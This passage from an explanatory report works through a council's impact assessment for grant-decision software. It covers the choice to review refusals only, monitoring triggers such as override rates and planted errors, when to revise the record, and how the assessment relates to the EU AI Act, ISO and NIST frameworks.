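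| Retirement: full review | Caseworkers are used to having a recommendation | Possible, significant: medium | They record their own view first | Head of casework | Comparison of first views with expert answers | Low |
| Retirement: refusals only | Caseworkers have no practice in judging strong applications | Possible, significant: medium | A few awards in each caseworker's workload | Head of casework | Comparison of decisions with expert answers | Low |

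When the council retires the system, it also needs to keep its log of decisions long enough to correct any mistakes found later, and delete personal data it no longer needs.

The ratings in the operation rows depend heavily on the policy's 4% line between medium and high risk. With the line anywhere between 3.5% and 4.9%, only review of refusals brings the risk down to medium. At 3%, all three options would have remained high, and at 6% all three would have been medium. The council should therefore put the numbers next to the labels, because a reader who saw only "medium" three times would think the options equally safe.

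### The choice and its reasons

The council chooses to review refusals only. This option has the lowest severity score of the three, needs 2,000 hours of review a year instead of 5,000, and exposes fewer files than full review. The council accepts that it will make 74 more wrongful awards a year than automation would, and that its awards will be solely automated decisions that need the statutory safeguards.

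The software wrongly refuses 120 of the 640 people with irregular earnings who are entitled to a grant. If caseworkers catch 30% of those errors, 84 people, or 13% of the group, are still wrongly refused. That is well above the 4% line, although the rate across all applicants is below it. Caseworkers would have to catch about 79% of this group's wrongful refusals to bring its rate under the line.

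The council thinks an employer's letter covering the whole year might achieve that, but it hasn't tested this. So it records the choice on the condition that caseworkers keep deciding these applications without the software until a trial shows that they reach the 79%. If they fall short and the council still wants to use the software for this group, it has to consult the ICO first. The council should also use the silent run to check how often caseworkers already go wrong on these applications before it treats the old process as the safe one.

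If the trial succeeds, the number of entitled people refused each year will fall from 210 to about 151, and the severity score will fall from 1,324 to about 1,030.

The council should also record which results would have changed its decision. Automation would have had a lower score than review of refusals if caseworkers had caught fewer than 5% of wrongful refusals or wrongly overturned more than 12% of correct ones. An official who later sees either result in the monitoring data will know that the original reasons no longer hold.

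In the sign-off section of the ICO's sample DPIA, named people approve the measures and the remaining risks. Anyone who overrules the data protection officer or departs from the views of the people consulted must explain why. If a claimants' group told the council to review awards too, the record would have to contain the council's answer.

### What to monitor once the scheme is running

According to the ICO, a key part of risk monitoring is analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject a system's output. The ICO's *Human review* calls for organisations to log every override with the reason for it, and to set and document tolerances.

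The council can calculate the figures to expect with the employer's letter in use. The trigger for time is a judgement, but every other trigger in the table is about three standard deviations or more from the expected figure, so a figure would rarely cross it by chance.

| Indicator | Expected | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications the software refuses | 40% | Above 52% in any week |
| Refusals overridden, regular earnings | 3.4% | Below 1.5% or above 5.5% in a quarter |
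| Refusals overridden, irregular earnings | 25% | Below 12% or above 38% in a quarter |
| Planted errors caught, regular earnings | 30% | Below 15% of the last 100 |
| Planted errors caught, irregular earnings | 79% | Below 65% of the last 100 |
| Typical time per refusal | 30 minutes | Below 15 minutes |
| Successful reviews on request | 2 a month | More than 6 in a month, or none in a quarter |
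| Awards found wrong in the monthly checks | 20 of 600 a year | More than 34 |

A low override rate is the hardest of these to interpret. Suppose caseworkers override 1% of the 3,600 refusals of people with regular earnings, which is 36 cases. This could happen because the software has improved and wrongly refuses only 30 people. If caseworkers find nine of them and overturn 27 correct refusals, 21 people remain wrongly refused. The same rate could also occur if the software is as bad as before, with 180 wrongful refusals, and caseworkers have stopped reading the files. If they find 18 of the wrongful refusals and overturn 18 correct ones, 162 people remain wrongly refused.

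Planted errors can distinguish the two explanations, because caseworkers catch 30% of errors if the first explanation is right and 10% if the second is. Time per case also helps, though a caseworker can leave a file open without reviewing it. Which explanation is right also affects the council's legal position, because the ICO may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers can't show that they genuinely assessed the outputs.

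Comparing reviewers works only if they get similar cases. The council should allocate refusals between its two caseworkers at random, so that one doesn't receive all the fishermen's cases. Each would then review about 500 refusals a quarter and override about 28. If one overrides 40 and the other 12, the gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show which of them is right. To find out, the council has to compare how many planted errors each one catches.

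The council also needs to compare groups of applicants. The expected override rate is seven times higher for irregular earners than for everyone else because the software is wrong about them more often. An equal rate for both would suggest that caseworkers are missing errors or overriding correct results. For other groups, such as ethnic minorities, the council can compare the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch, which doesn't depend on how many errors the software makes.

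The number of successful reviews on request can fall for good or bad reasons. A quarter with none would probably mean that letters had stopped arriving or that the contact link was broken, so the council also treats this as a trigger.

Developers may also want to retrain the software on the override log. Caseworkers make about 223 overrides a year, and 74 of them are mistakes. If the supplier treated every override as correct, a third of the new training examples would be wrong. The ICO warns that reviewers can introduce errors into a system's future decisions in this way. The council should retrain only on cases that its experts have settled.

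### When to add scrutiny, switch option or stop

When a result crosses a trigger, the council should first investigate, because some breaches have harmless causes, such as a seasonal rise in weak applications. It might plant more errors, have a second person recheck a month of refusals, or interview the caseworkers.

The council should reconsider its option if the measured rates pass the break-even values it wrote down. However, it can't simply drop the reviewers if they catch almost nothing. The council assessed the remaining risk of full automation as high, so it would have to consult the ICO, improve the software or go back to caseworkers deciding from the files. Adding reviewers is easier, and would become worthwhile for any group if the monthly checks showed that more than 25% of its awards were wrong.

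Meanwhile, refused applicants may have been receiving solely automated decisions without knowing it. The ICO suggests extra human scrutiny in these circumstances, or making sure a lawful basis and safeguards are in place in case the decisions have effectively become automated. If the council gives everyone it refuses the same rights to reasons and a review from the first day, they stay protected even if the caseworkers' review fails.

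Suspension is meant for faults that keep affecting more people. Suppose an update wrongly refuses another 2,000 people a year, about 38 a week. The software normally refuses about 77 of the 192 weekly applicants, and the fault would raise this to 115, or 60%, which would cross the 52% trigger straight away. If the council then went back to the old version, it could reopen the 38 or so wrongful refusals, whereas Michigan's false accusations built up for nearly two years. This check takes almost no work because nobody has to review individual cases or know the right decisions. It would miss a fault that wrongly refused some people and wrongly paid the same number of others.

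The ICO suggests planning a fallback, including how long it can run while developers fix the fault. It also suggests the option of letting the software keep processing applications while staff check them manually. For the council, this would mean the full review it rejected earlier.

### When to revise the record

Article 35(11) requires a review, where necessary, at least when the risk changes. The ICO calls the DPIA a "live" document and notes that the people a system deals with may change or adapt their behaviour to it.

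The risk can change even if the software stays the same. Suppose a factory closes and many residents take seasonal work, raising the share of applicants with irregular earnings from 10% to 20%. If the software is still wrong in 20% of their cases and 3.3% of everyone else's, its overall error rate rises from 5% to about 6.7%. Full review makes fewer errors than automation once that rate passes 6.25%, so one of the comparisons in the original record has reversed.

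The council should therefore recalculate its table when the mix of applicants shifts, when the supplier updates the software, when the scheme's rules or data sources change, and when a trigger leads it to change a safeguard. It should also do this when the law or guidance changes, including when the ICO publishes its final guidance and later its statutory code, and once a year to catch anything these events miss. The ICO wants organisations to log every change and release, and it regards overly frequent updates as a possible sign that nobody is checking them properly.

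The council should keep each version of the assessment on file, along with the error rates used in it. If the council later has to explain a wrong refusal, it will need the version that applied on the day of the refusal.

### Other assessments the record can serve

A public body may have to assess the same system under several regimes. It can combine these assessments, and the ICO does not object as long as the result contains everything a DPIA requires.

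| Framework | Status | What it asks for | What the council's record would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (fundamental rights impact assessment) | Law for public bodies and some others that use high-risk systems | Affected groups, harms, human oversight, and what happens if harm occurs | How long and how often the system will run; notice to the authority that supervises the market |
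| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary international standard; organisations can seek certification | A management system for all of an organisation's AI | Objectives, internal audits and reviews across every system |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary guidance | A way to assess an AI system's effects on people and society | Effects beyond applicants, such as those on staff and the local area |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US framework | Work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage | Little, though the council would have to sort it differently |

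The AI Act's assessment is the closest equivalent. Once the delayed high-risk duties apply in December 2027, an Irish council with the same scheme would have to complete one before first use. The Act lets an organisation build on an existing DPIA, so the council wouldn't need to describe its reviewers twice. But the assessment covers more rights than data protection, and a council that concentrated on accuracy and privacy could easily miss, for example, that disabled applicants struggled with its online form.

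ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management policy serve similar purposes because both concern the organisation rather than one system. Certification would show that the council has a working process for managing AI, but not that its caseworkers catch 30% of errors.

The NIST headings fit the grant example well. The risk management policy belongs under "govern", the classification of decisions and the list of harms under "map", the silent run and planted errors under "measure", and the safeguards and triggers under "manage".

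None of the four frameworks supplies the ratio between wrongful refusals and wrongful awards, or a rule for choosing between automation and human review, so an organisation could satisfy all four and still choose the option that harms more people.

### What a public record can show

The UK requires central government departments and arm's-length bodies to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. According to the ICO, the register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, including tools for welfare fraud detection and Universal Credit risk scoring. That requirement doesn't cover councils, but ours could publish its record anyway.

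Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check shows how useful a few precise sentences can be. It gives the order of the work and the three human roles described earlier, which helped settle the journalists' conflicting accounts of the pilot.

The description is much less useful for judging whether those three people were an effective safeguard, even though three roles in sequence look reassuring. It doesn't show how often the first employee rejected incorrect flags or whether the model treated women and men alike. The live pilot raised doubts about both. To address them in its published record, a council would have to include the rates from its own tests, broken down by group, and keep them up to date.

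### Whether assessments become paperwork

Critics of impact assessments argue that organisations write them to satisfy a rule after they have already made the decision. The ICO's audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools give this some support. Its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* examined how these companies weighed privacy against aims such as accuracy. They typically recorded these trade-offs in a DPIA or product specification, and a product manager or lawyer signed them off. But several had recorded no assessment, and others couldn't show that they had considered the trade-offs at all.

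One supplier had recorded its main design decisions in a DPIA, but the ICO found that the document left out the benefits and risks of the available approaches and didn't explain how the company had balanced competing interests. The company also hadn't kept the DPIA up to date, and in some cases it was doing something different from what it had recorded. A DPIA that records only the chosen option can't help anyone compare automation with human review.

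The audits covered companies that build recruitment tools, and the report doesn't give the number of companies with each fault. The audits are therefore better evidence that empty assessments exist than of how common they are.

A thorough assessment can also fail if the right people don't see it, as with the 2014 analysis of averaging that never reached everyone who approved Robodebt. The ICO's *Risks and data protection impact assessments (DPIA)* states that an organisation hasn't reduced the risk if it doesn't act on a DPIA's results. The ICO wants the outcomes recorded in project plans and risk registers, where someone has to deal with them by a set date.

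Defenders of the DPIA can reply that it gives courts and regulators something to test. In the Bridges case on facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's DPIA had failed to assess the risks to people's rights properly. But the court's review came after the police had used the technology on the public, and only because someone went to court, which few refused grant applicants will do.

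The strongest protection is probably to write entries that can turn out to be wrong. Nobody could later check whether the council had kept to an entry such as "Staff will receive training to mitigate automation bias". A better entry would be "Caseworkers will catch at least 65% of planted errors in refusals of irregular earners, and the head of casework will stop using the software for this group if they don't". This gives an auditor a target to check and identifies who must act if it is missed, and how. Such an entry is harder to write because the council has to run the trial first.
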